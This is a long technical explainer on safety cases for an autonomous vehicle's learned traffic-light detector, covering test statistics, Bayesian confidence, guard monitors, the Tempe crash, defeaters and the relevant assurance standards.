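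Zeros in the matrix are another weak point. The network never mistook any of the 398 images from the far left of the taxiway for the right-hand side, so the chain gives this mistake a probability of zero, even though the true rate could be as high as 0.75% at 95% confidence. The researchers calculated confidence intervals for the whole system, but they left out transitions they hadn't observed, and the software could handle only four time steps within two hours.

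In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), Watson, Alur and colleagues divided the TaxiNet images by lighting. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91% of bright images and 54% of dark ones. The table shows the calculated worst-case probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline within 40 time steps, if it has at least a 90% chance of starting on the centreline and pointing straight ahead.

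| Lighting | Probability of straying too far |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright taxiway and far too low for a dark one, because pooling treats the lighting as if it changed at random from one step to the next. A safety case should therefore use a separate matrix for each important condition in the operational design domain. Here the results would justify a ban on operating in the dark, although even 3% is much too high for an aircraft in service.

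An error table from one town may also be wrong for the next. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025), Peper, Miao and colleagues replace each single probability in the model with a range and calculate the worst result that the ranges allow. They then use data from the new environment to work out how likely it is that the true probabilities there fall within those ranges. For example, an engineer might be 90% sure that the ranges hold in the new town, and claim that at least 99% of runs are safe if they do. Widening the ranges makes them more likely to hold in the new town but lowers the share of runs that the engineer can claim are safe.

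Peper and colleagues have tried this only on an artificial route-following task and a simple simulated car that must climb a hill. Still, the two-part claim suits a safety case well, because a reviewer can see which part needs new evidence when the vehicle moves to a new environment.

### Why tests on recorded drives can mislead

The software's outputs can't change a recording. If the software steers badly at one image, the next image still shows the view of a driver who steered well. In a closed-loop test, the software's outputs affect its next inputs, so a small error can put the vehicle somewhere the recording doesn't cover.

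Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, compared steering error with driving performance for 45 networks that steer a car directly from camera images. At several stages of training, they calculated each network's error on recorded drives, then had it attempt 25 trips in the CARLA simulator. Among the better half of the results, the correlation between average squared error and the share of trips completed had a magnitude of only 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Two networks had similar errors on the recordings, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every trip, typically by turning at the wrong time or in the wrong direction.

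Adding images from two cameras facing 30 degrees left and right raised the correlation to 0.77. Those images resemble what a car sees after it has drifted off course, which recordings of good driving rarely show. This finding is useful to anyone who must rely on recorded data.

In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) tested three public steering networks on 90 simulated scenarios, first on prepared images and then in control of the car, and compared the two results for each scenario. A network passed the first test if its average steering error was below 2.5 degrees, and the second if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre.

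| Network | Scenarios passed on prepared images | Of these, failed in the closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 53 | 40 |
| Chauffeur | 75 | 57 |
| Komanda | 66 | 53 |

When the network controlled the car, 77% of the passes on prepared images became failures. In one scenario the steering was never more than a degree wrong, but the errors accumulated until the car was more than 1.5 metres off centre. Only two failures on prepared images became passes, both on roads too short for the car to drift far. The comparison is slightly harsh on the prepared-image test because it sets an average error against a maximum deviation. But the researchers also looked for kinds of road or weather in which that test could replace the closed-loop one, and their best rule for predicting agreement was right only about 71% of the time.

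A traffic-light detector doesn't steer, so its errors don't accumulate in this way, but its guard creates a different kind of feedback. When the map guard slows the vehicle, the camera takes more images before the line, which gives the detector more chances to find the light. Slowing down also widens the gap to a lorry that may be hiding the light. A recording made at a steady 50 km/h contains neither effect, so it can't show how often an alarm leads to a stop.

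### Newer benchmarks

Recorded tests have improved since then. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for driving systems that other researchers had tested both on recordings and in closed loop. The recorded test, NAVSIM, scores a four-second driving plan while other vehicles follow their recorded paths. The closed-loop test, Bench2Drive, uses 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator.

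An older measure, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path, did not correlate to a statistically significant degree with the closed-loop score. The rank correlation was −0.36 over seven systems, where −1 would be ideal because a smaller distance is better. NAVSIM's combined score, which covers collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, comfort and progress, had a correlation of 0.90 over eight systems. The combined score is therefore much better for choosing between designs, although eight systems is a small sample.

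The details are less encouraging for a safety case, because the collision part of the score had a correlation of only 0.45, compared with 0.83 for progress along the route. One reason is that all eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100 on collisions, so there was little difference to compare. SafeDrive had the best collision score but came fifth in the closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving, but they also say that the test protocol for this comparison reports slow driving separately, so the cause remains unclear.

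The closed-loop score doesn't measure safety either. Bench2Drive multiplies a route's score by 0.7 for running a red light, so a car that finishes the route after running one red light scores 70, while a car that drives faultlessly but gets stuck 65% of the way along scores 65. The highest-scoring of the eight systems completed 70% of its routes without an infraction. Even a perfect record on all 220 routes would show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 1.4% of such routes end in failure, and that limit is far higher than one approach in 500,000.

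*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (August 2026), a survey, adds that tests on recorded drives often penalise a valid manoeuvre because the human driver chose a different one. Closed-loop results depend on the simulator's physics, the software that converts a plan into steering and braking, and chance. The survey recommends using at least one test of each kind. This is sensible for the red-light vehicle too, because recordings provide real images and a simulator shows what happens after the vehicle acts.

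### How faithful must the simulator be?

A closed-loop result is only as good as the parts of the simulator that affect it. For the red-light vehicle, those parts are the camera images, the braking, the other traffic, and how often each situation occurs.

Before relying on simulated images, Ul Haq and colleagues simulated drives similar to a set of real recordings and found that the networks' steering errors were comparable on both. That supports using simulated images for these networks, although Chauffeur did relatively better on real ones. Comparable average error is not enough for a traffic-light detector, because different failures can produce the same average. Engineers could rebuild some real approaches in the simulator and compare the distance at which the detector first finds each light and the length of each run of misses.

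Braking is easier to check, because trials on wet and dry roads give stopping distances that the simulator should reproduce. The instant stops in the guard experiments by Guerin and colleagues would fail this check.

Engineers choose the mix of situations in a simulation. Ul Haq and colleagues could vary 32 features of the road, vehicles, weather and surroundings, including snow and rain, while the real recordings they used for comparison were all made in sunny weather. The main advantage of simulation is that engineers can stage a situation such as a missed light in fog, with a lorry close behind, as often as they like without endangering anyone. Simulation can estimate the probability of failure in a given situation, but engineers need road data to estimate how often that situation occurs. For this reason, a million simulated miles can't replace a million road miles in a statistical claim.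 The vehicle also won't meet an unfamiliar type of traffic light in the simulator unless someone has modelled one.

### Three million miles without a failure

If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ per mile, the probability of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−λ*n*). To support a limit on the rate with 95% confidence, testers choose *n* so that a vehicle exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

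e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so *n* = 3.0/λ

To support a limit of one failure per million miles, the vehicle has to drive about 3 million miles without a failure. One failure raises the distance to 4.7 million miles, and two raise it to 6.3 million. The red-light budget requires only 90% confidence in the guarded system's claim, which takes 2.3 million failure-free miles, a distance a large test fleet could drive.

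Rarer events are much harder to test for. The budget allows one crash from this hazard in 10 million miles, and confirming that directly would take 30 million miles of testing without such a crash. For deaths, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) cites a figure of 275 million miles without a fatality, from a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

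These distances assume that the test miles resemble future miles and that the outcome of each mile is independent of the others. A vehicle that passes the same 40 lights every day violates the second assumption. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who doubts that successive miles are independent. More failures then require more driving before confidence recovers, and consecutive failures require even more. The paper also finds that confidence can rise further after a failure than after none. A plausible reason is that an unbroken run of successes could mean only that the test kept repeating one easy case, which a mixture of outcomes rules out.

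*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that confidence in this sense is not the probability that the vehicle is within the limit. To state that probability, an assessor has to say how likely they thought it was, before the test, that the vehicle was within the limit.

### Letting component evidence shorten the drive

Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. Component tests, proofs about the guard's software and braking trials can all influence the prior. But a complete prior assigns a probability to every possible rate, and nobody has evidence that detailed.

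Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to make only one or two statements that the evidence can support, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is below this value". Many priors are consistent with these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest final confidence in the claim.

Suppose the component evidence makes an assessor 90% confident that the vehicle enters on red at most once in 10 million miles. The claim to support is the weaker one of at most once in a million miles. The most pessimistic prior then has two parts:

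- The 90% belongs somewhere between zero and one failure per 10 million miles. The worst choice is exactly one per 10 million, because within this range it is the rate that makes a clean record least likely. A clean record therefore supports it least.
- The remaining 10% could lie anywhere above that. The worst choice is just over one per million, because it breaks the claim and is more likely to give a clean record than any higher rate.

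After *n* miles without a failure, Bayes' theorem gives

confidence in the claim = 0.9e^(−*n*/10,000,000) / [0.9e^(−*n*/10,000,000) + 0.1e^(−*n*/1,000,000)]

For this to reach 95%, the first term in the denominator must be 19 times the second:

9 × e^(0.9*n*/1,000,000) = 19

*n* = 1,000,000 × ln(19/9) / 0.9 ≈ 830,000 miles

That is little more than a quarter of the 3 million miles needed without the component evidence. The saving depends heavily on the prior, though:

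| Confidence before driving | Rate it refers to | Failure-free miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 10 million miles | 830,000 |
| 80% | 1 in 10 million miles | 1.73 million |
| 50% | 1 in 10 million miles | 3.27 million |
| 90% | 1 in 2 million miles | 1.49 million |
| 90% | 1 in 1 million miles | No distance is enough |

In the last row, the worst-case prior puts both parts at almost the same rate, so a clean record can't distinguish them and confidence stays at 90%. Component evidence therefore shortens the drive only if it supports a stricter limit than the one in the final claim. The red-light budget wouldn't be strict enough, because it lets the guarded sensor fail once in a million approaches, or once in 2 million miles, and the planner and brakes use up the rest of the allowance. To justify the first row, the components would have to fail about ten times less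 often than their budget allows.

An assessor who started with 95% confidence in the stricter limit would need no road miles. That should worry a reviewer, because it would leave nothing for the road test to check. The team should base the prior on written evidence and set it before the test starts. They must also exclude from the prior any miles that the assessor will count later, or the same driving would count twice.

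The method can support a claim with relatively little failure-free operation, but it needs far more evidence after a failure. If the assessor has only the 90% statement, the most pessimistic prior after a failure places the 90% at a failure rate of zero. The failure rules out that rate, so no confidence in the claim remains. To recover any, the assessor also has to justify a lowest plausible failure rate. In an example from *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, 69 million fatality-free miles are enough under the assumed prior beliefs, compared with RAND's 275 million. But if 43 deaths occur, the conservative method needs 10 to 20 times as many miles as the other methods.

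### Takeovers hide the outcome

All these calculations require somebody to decide whether each mile contained a failure. This is harder when a test driver takes over, because nobody sees what the vehicle would have done. The example in the Adelard report had 110 disengagements in 1.4 million miles. If one of them prevented an entry on red, the record contains a failure, and the distance required for a limit of one failure per million miles rises from 3.0 to 4.7 million miles.

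The number of disengagements also depends on what drivers are told. If a company tells its drivers to intervene earlier, disengagements rise and crashes probably fall, although the software is the same. To use disengagements in a safety case, analysts have to reconstruct each one in a simulator and estimate what would have happened if the driver had not intervened. The result depends on how realistically the simulator represents the vehicle and the people around it.

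Driverless fleets avoid this problem because nobody is in the vehicle to take over. In 2025, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo published a comparison with human drivers covering 56.7 million driverless miles in four American cities up to January of that year. They counted Waymo vehicles involved in crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault. The human figures came from police-reported crashes in the same areas, adjusted for unreported injury crashes and for the places where Waymo drives most. Waymo's rate of crashes with suspected serious or fatal injuries was 85% lower than the human rate, and its rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96% lower.

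This is much better evidence about a whole system than any number of disengagements. Its main weaknesses are that the company analysed its own fleet, that the human crash rates are estimates, and that serious crashes are so rare that the margin of error is wide. The fleet also used more than one version of the software over that distance. Deaths are so rare that 56.7 million miles is too few to establish the fleet's death rate, and is well short of RAND's 275 million. The intersection figure does not measure how often the vehicles run red lights, because it includes crashes in which another driver ran one.

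### The Tempe crash

In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its final report in 2019. The vehicle, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 44 miles per hour, and its records gave investigators this sequence:

| Time before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
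| 5.6 seconds | Detected the woman by radar and labelled her a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 seconds | Switched its label between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 seconds | Labelled her a bicycle |
| 1.5 seconds | Labelled her "other" and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 seconds | Labelled her a bicycle again, recognised the danger, and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 seconds | Sounded an alert and started to slow the vehicle |

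The sensors first detected her more than 100 metres away. A car at this speed needs about 58 metres to stop, assuming the same braking and one-second delay as for the red-light vehicle, so there was plenty of time to stop.

The failures came afterwards. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was crossing. Its designers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing. Uber had added the one-second delay because it was worried about false alarms. The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which could have acted as a guard, but Uber disabled it whenever the automated system was driving. The only remaining guard was the test driver, who was looking at a phone. The safety board named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and criticised Uber's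 safety management.

A test that counted detections would have recorded this encounter as a success. A test that checked labels would have found the misclassifications, but not the lost history, the delay or the disabled brake. A closed-loop test with a pedestrian crossing mid-block could have exposed all of these if it used the same settings as the vehicle on the road.

### A good record can hide a weak part

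The reverse problem arises when the whole system performs well. Suppose that, once in 2 million approaches, each of two vehicles misses a red light and gives no alarm. In the first vehicle, the detector misses one light in 20,000 and the guard catches 99% of the misses. In the second, the detector misses one in 2,000 and the guard catches 99.9%. No practical road test could distinguish the two vehicles by counting these failures.

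However, an old map would affect them very differently. If it reduced the guard's coverage to 90% in both, the first vehicle would have an unprotected miss once in 200,000 approaches and the second once in 20,000. A good system record therefore can't support a claim about the detector alone, and it is little reason to fit the same detector to a vehicle with a different guard. The detector can also deteriorate without the record showing it, for as long as the guard keeps catching its errors.

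*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) recommends analysing the whole system and also examining the learned component in detail. It defines a network's failure probability by weighting each input by how often it occurs in operation, which makes the component's figure comparable with a rate per demand. Road testing can help to estimate this figure if the vehicle records every error that the guard catches. In 3 million miles, the red-light vehicle would approach about 1.5 million red lights. It would miss about 75 of them with the first detector and about 750 with the second, so the logs would show which detector relied more on the guard, even if the vehicle never entered a junction on red with either.

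## Putting the argument together and reviewing it

A safety case has to let a stranger follow each step from the detector's recordings to the claim about the vehicle, and see where a step might fail. The red-light vehicle's safety case has most of the material it needs, but one claim in its budget has no realistic support. The map guard can't detect when a red light is read as green, so the detector alone would have to limit that error to at most one approach in 2 million.

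Suppose the designers add a second guard. Every traffic light on the permitted roads broadcasts its colour by radio, and the vehicle crosses only if the detector and the radio both report green. If this radio check catches 99% of misread lights, the detector can be allowed to misread one red light in 20,000 approaches, the same limit as for missed lights.

The claim about the guarded sensor now depends on four figures instead of three. With a 1.7% chance of error in each, the total doubt could reach almost 7%, so each figure needs 98.75% confidence to keep the total at 5%. The detector therefore has to complete about 88,000 approaches without a miss or a misreading, up from 80,000. Each guard has to catch about 440 real errors in a row.

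### The case in eight claims

| | Claim | Link that the engineers must justify |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The team has recordings of 88,000 approaches, with a correct label and a logged detector output for every image | The labels and logs are trustworthy |
| 2 | On every one of those approaches, the detector reported red in time and no false green lasted past the last braking point | Images become demands |
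| 3 | On mapped town roads, in daylight and up to 50 km/h, the detector misses at most one red light in 20,000 and misreads at most one in 20,000 | The test data represent operation |
| 4 | The map guard catches at least 99% of the missed lights in time, and the radio check at least 99% of the misread ones | The guards catch these errors, not easier ones |
| 5 | The guarded sensor gives neither "red" nor an alarm in time at most once in a million approaches | The calculation allows for failures that sensor and guard share |
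| 6 | The planner, brakes and recovery action together fail at most once in a million approaches | Recovery works in time |
| 7 | Closed-loop tests and 2.3 million road miles give the results that claims 3 to 6 predict | System tests agree with the calculation |
| 8 | The vehicle enters a junction on red at most once in 500,000 approaches to a red light | Claims 5 and 6 cover every way of entering on red |

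Needless stops are a separate hazard, and the vehicle needs another branch of the case for them.

The link from claim 1 to claim 2 is the easiest to check. A reviewer can pick 50 approaches at random, apply the team's written definition of a miss, and see whether the count matches the team's.

The link to claim 3 is much harder to establish. Developers often split one collection of images into training and test sets. NCC Group's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which Adelard produced for the British nuclear regulator, warns that a test of this kind shows only that the model fits the data, not that it will behave as intended in service, because both sets have the same gaps. The report also treats the distribution of inputs as part of the operating conditions. Two towns with the same weather and speed limits would therefore count as different operating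 conditions if one had far more lights with old housings. In SACE, their guidance on autonomous systems, Hawkins and colleagues ask whether the tests cover enough combinations of conditions as well as each condition separately. For traffic lights, one combination could be a low sun behind a light that hangs above the road, with a lorry in front.

For claim 4, the engineers have to measure coverage on errors made by the installed version of the detector and decide how separate the guard must be. Hawkins and colleagues write that a monitor "should be independent from the components it is monitoring" but may use the same inputs. Bloomfield and colleagues give a similar input stream as an example of what could make the sensor and guard fail together. For cameras, their warning is safer to follow. The map and the radio avoid that particular problem.

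Claim 6 needs braking trials in the conditions where the detector tends to fail, with the clock starting when the alarm is due.

Claim 7 covers the detector's errors as well as entries on red. At the limits in claim 3, the detector would miss about 58 red lights in 2.3 million miles and misread another 58. If the logs contain 200 missed lights, claim 3 is false and the calculation needs correcting, even if the guard caught all 200.

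### Reviewing a weak version

A much shorter argument might read: "The detector scores 0.9 and the guard catches 99% of anomalies, so the system is safe."

A reviewer can start by reading the argument generously, assuming that the detector reports 90% of red lights in time, that the "anomalies" are the lights it misses, and that every alarm ends in a stop. The vehicle then fails on one approach in 1,000, or about once every 2,000 miles. That is 1,000 times the failure rate allowed for the guarded sensor, so the argument fails even if its figures are accepted.

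The figures may also mean that the vehicle fails on one approach in ten, if the anomalies were images with artificial fog and the guard catches none of the detector's ordinary misses. This uncertainty matters most because it alone can change the estimated failure rate a hundredfold.

| Gap | Evidence that would close it | Narrower claim that the present evidence allows |
|---|---|---|
| "0.9" has no measure or unit | A count of timely reports per approach | The detector scored 0.9 on a named measure and test set |
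| Nothing connects the test set to the road | Tests on a sample of the town's lights, seasons and times of day | The score applies to images like those in the test |
| "Anomalies" may not be detector errors | The share of this detector's missed lights that the guard catches in time | The guard rejects 99% of the kinds of unusual image in the test |
| There is no false alarm rate | Needless alarms per approach, and how often they cause harm | No claim about useful operation |
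| Misread colours may be missing | A count of lasting false greens, and a test of whatever guards against them | The argument covers missed lights only |
| An alarm isn't a stop | Alarm times, plus braking trials that continue until the vehicle stops | The guard raises an alarm |
| "Safe" has no hazard, rate or conditions | A hazard analysis and a budget | No claim about the vehicle's safety |

An honest version, with some invented details, might read: "On 2,000 daytime images from one town, version 3 of the detector found 90% of the labelled traffic lights. Its guard rejected 99% of 500 images with artificial fog." An engineer could use these results to decide whether the detector and guard are worth testing on approaches to real traffic lights, but the results don't support any claim about whether the system stops at red lights.

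### Defeaters that concern measures

The Adelard team collected defeaters partly through two workshops, with participants from the Ministry of Defence and Dstl and specialists from the United States and Germany. Several of the defeaters on its lists concern measures, and most of them apply to the weak argument:

- The sensor's metrics don't adequately measure safety.
- The metrics are hard to compare and combine.
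- No validated model exists for inferring the sensor's reliability.
- Nobody has sufficiently validated the guard's confidence measure.
- The guard sometimes takes too long to complete its checks.
- The guard's own false negatives undermine confidence in it.

For metrics that don't measure safety, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend justifying the link between each metric and the hazard analysis, as the red-light budget does. They suggest only further research for metrics that are hard to combine, which doesn't help an engineer who has to finish a safety case this year. The red-light budget avoids this problem by counting everything per approach.

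NCC Group is stricter about confidence measures than the 2021 report, and advises engineers not to base any reliability calculation on a model's confidence value.

An engineer can respond to a defeater by adding evidence, simplifying the design or making a smaller claim. Bloomfield and colleagues also include changing the argument. The problem of misread colours shows how these four responses differ.

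More evidence is the right response when the sample is too small and collecting more is practical. Without the radio check, the vehicle would have to drive about 16 million miles without misreading a red light. More evidence doesn't help when it is of the wrong kind. In the weak argument, another 10,000 foggy images would provide no information about lights that the detector misses on a clear day.

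Adelard's examples of a simpler design include less complex alerts and algorithms, which could help when a guard is too slow. The red-light vehicle needed an extra part, but its logic is simple. The detector and the radio can each report red, green or nothing, so a tester can check all nine combinations in minutes. Only one combination lets the vehicle cross.

The safety case can make a smaller claim that covers only roads where every traffic light broadcasts its colour. This is often the easiest response, but it works only if something keeps the vehicle on those roads.

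Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish arguments that a component is correct from arguments that it is reliable enough. Engineers could prove that the comparison of the two colours is correct and claim only a measured reliability for the detector and the radio. For a guard that uses machine learning, they suggest arguing for reliability, because the guard's behaviour may be impossible to verify fully.

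An engineer who has answered a defeater should keep it on record, because a later change may make it apply again. For example, a new supplier for the radio units would reopen the question of misread colours.

The people who wrote the case are badly placed to find its flaws. The Adelard report suggests writing a counter-case to try to refute the claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which concerns advanced AI models, recommends challengers from inside and outside the company whose explicit goal is to find flaws in the developer's reasoning. Hawkins and colleagues add that reviewers of a high-risk design may have to come from a different organisation.

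### What current guidance requires

Guidance exists for both the learned component and the whole system. *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (Safety Critical Systems Club, 2020) separates three levels: the computation, where the aim is to prevent faults; the architecture, where the aim is to tolerate them; and the platform, where the aim is to specify the right behaviour. These levels roughly match the sensor, the sensor with its guard, and the vehicle.

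York's best-known method for the component is AMLAS, which *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out for safety cases. Its six stages run from defining the component's role, through requirements, data, training and verification, to deployment. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes claims about safety from claims about performance because "safety is inherently context-sensitive". In its road-sign example, a detector reads a sign correctly but puts it in the wrong place. An accuracy score for sign labels would count that reading as correct, but a car on a motorway might then stop on the main carriageway for a sign that applies only to vehicles leaving it.

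ISO/PAS 8800 separates analysis of the AI from analysis of the system. It is a publicly available specification, an interim document that ISO must later turn into a full standard, renew or withdraw.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes a similar division in its concept paper on machine learning, which combines a safety assessment of the system with "learning assurance" for the trained part. Where engineers can't fully examine a network, the paper allows them to compensate partly, for example by monitoring the network's outputs and switching to a conventional backup.

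For the whole system, SACE requires evidence at each level of the design. The team must show that the tests were sufficient and that they were passed, and must justify that the test environment is "sufficiently representative of the real operating domain". A team that tested only in a simulator would therefore have to justify that the simulator is representative enough.

UL 4600 is an American standard for evaluating vehicles that drive without human supervision. Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, quote its definition, under which a safety case must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". According to the *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the standard provides criteria for assessing a safety case but doesn't prescribe the case's form. UL adds that the standard sets no pass mark or acceptable level of risk.

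ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when a camera can't see a light against a low sun. According to Wagner and Carlan, the standard calls such situations "triggering conditions". It also requires a criterion for the "absence of an unreasonable level of risk", which can be a number, such as a maximum rate of incidents per hour, or a qualitative statement.

| Document | Applies mainly to | Edition |
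|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | Learned component | Version 1.1, in use by May 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | 2024 |
| EASA concept paper | Learned component and its system | Second issue, March 2024; EASA proposed formal guidance in November 2025 |
| SACE | Whole system | Version 1.1, July 2026, with a revised verification stage |
| UL 4600 | Whole system | Third edition, March 2023, which added lorries |
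| ISO 21448 | Vehicle function, including its sensors | 2022 |

None of these documents specifies how often a vehicle may enter a junction on red. SACE assumes that somebody has already defined "sufficiently safe", and describes how hard it is to do so. The UK Law Commission asked the public whether a self-driving car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no accidents, or safer than the average driver. No option won a majority. A team that follows all the guidance therefore still has to justify either the limit it chose or its decision not to set one.

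### Should a safety case state its confidence as a number?

Assessors disagree about how to express the remaining doubt. The dispute is more about everything the test results depend on than about the results themselves, which are counts.

In Claim 3, for example, the 88,000 clean approaches give 98.75% confidence in the detector's miss rate if they are representative of the town. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that they aren't, because the test vehicles rarely visited the older districts. Confidence in the miss rate could then be as low as about 89%, and confidence in the guarded sensor could fall from 95% to 85%. Driving more miles on the same streets would not reduce that 10% chance.

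Supporters of numerical estimates want that 10% in the safety case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* proposes giving probabilities to the claims in an argument, for example through a variation of the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, compare them and revise them. The estimates show where doubt is concentrated and how small doubts add up. They also reveal disagreement, since two reviewers who both call the data "adequate" may have doubts of 2% and 20% in mind.

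Sceptics ask where the 10% comes from. Nobody has records of a thousand similar test programmes to calculate it from, so the final "85%" looks like a measurement but is partly a guess. Bloomfield and colleagues call calculating such confidence very much a research topic. In many situations they would treat it qualitatively, working on each defeater until they judge it no longer a significant source of doubt. Here the team would test in the older districts, and confidence in the detector's miss rate would return to 98.75%.

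This is good practice because it produces new evidence where the case is weakest. Its main drawback is that it treats small doubts as zero. Twenty defeaters that each leave a 1% chance of error could together leave a 20% chance, even if a reviewer reasonably judged each one insignificant.

Other authors doubt that a statistical demonstration before deployment is realistic. NCC Group concludes that nobody can currently show AI components to be as reliable as conventional technology. It wants the safety case to argue instead that the system tolerates the AI's failures, that other parts prevent harm, or that using AI removes greater risks. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, hope only that a combination of new methods "may go some way" towards closing the gap. Wagner and Carlan accept deployment without conclusive proof,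 on the basis of testing, rigorous engineering, a good safety culture and feedback from operation. They reject the excuse that later updates will fix the bugs, and they want a violated safety indicator to trigger a response, which could include grounding the fleet.

That approach exposes the public while evidence accumulates, so it depends on indicators that reveal problems quickly. Suppose the red-light fleet drives 100,000 miles a month and fails five times as often as its budget allows. The first entry on red would take two months on average. Missed lights would give an earlier warning, because the fleet would log about 12 a month instead of the budgeted two or three.

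The safety case for the red-light vehicle can't be purely qualitative, because its top claim is a rate. The sensible compromise is to calculate with whatever the team has counted and list the other doubts beside the result. Where a doubt has no defensible probability, the team can show how the conclusion changes at 1%, 5% and 10%. The dispute over the probability hardly matters if the decision to deploy is the same at all three, but if the decision changes, the team knows to collect evidence about that doubt next.

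### A checklist for reviewers

1. Does the top claim name a hazard, a rate, a unit, the operating conditions and a level of confidence?
2. Can you trace every figure to a count, and to the versions of the sensor and guard now installed?
3. Did the team define a failure before it ran the tests?
4. Do the tests sample the places and conditions in which the system will operate, including difficult combinations?
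5. How many of this sensor's real failures did the team use to measure the guard's coverage?
6. Which sensor errors can the guard not detect by design, and what deals with those?
7. Did the recovery trials continue until the vehicle was safe, in conditions where the sensor tends to fail?
8. Do the road logs match the predicted numbers of sensor errors and alarms, as well as the number of harmful events?
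9. Which defeaters are still open, and did anyone outside the team look for more?
10. Which result would make the operator restrict or withdraw the vehicle, and who would notice it?
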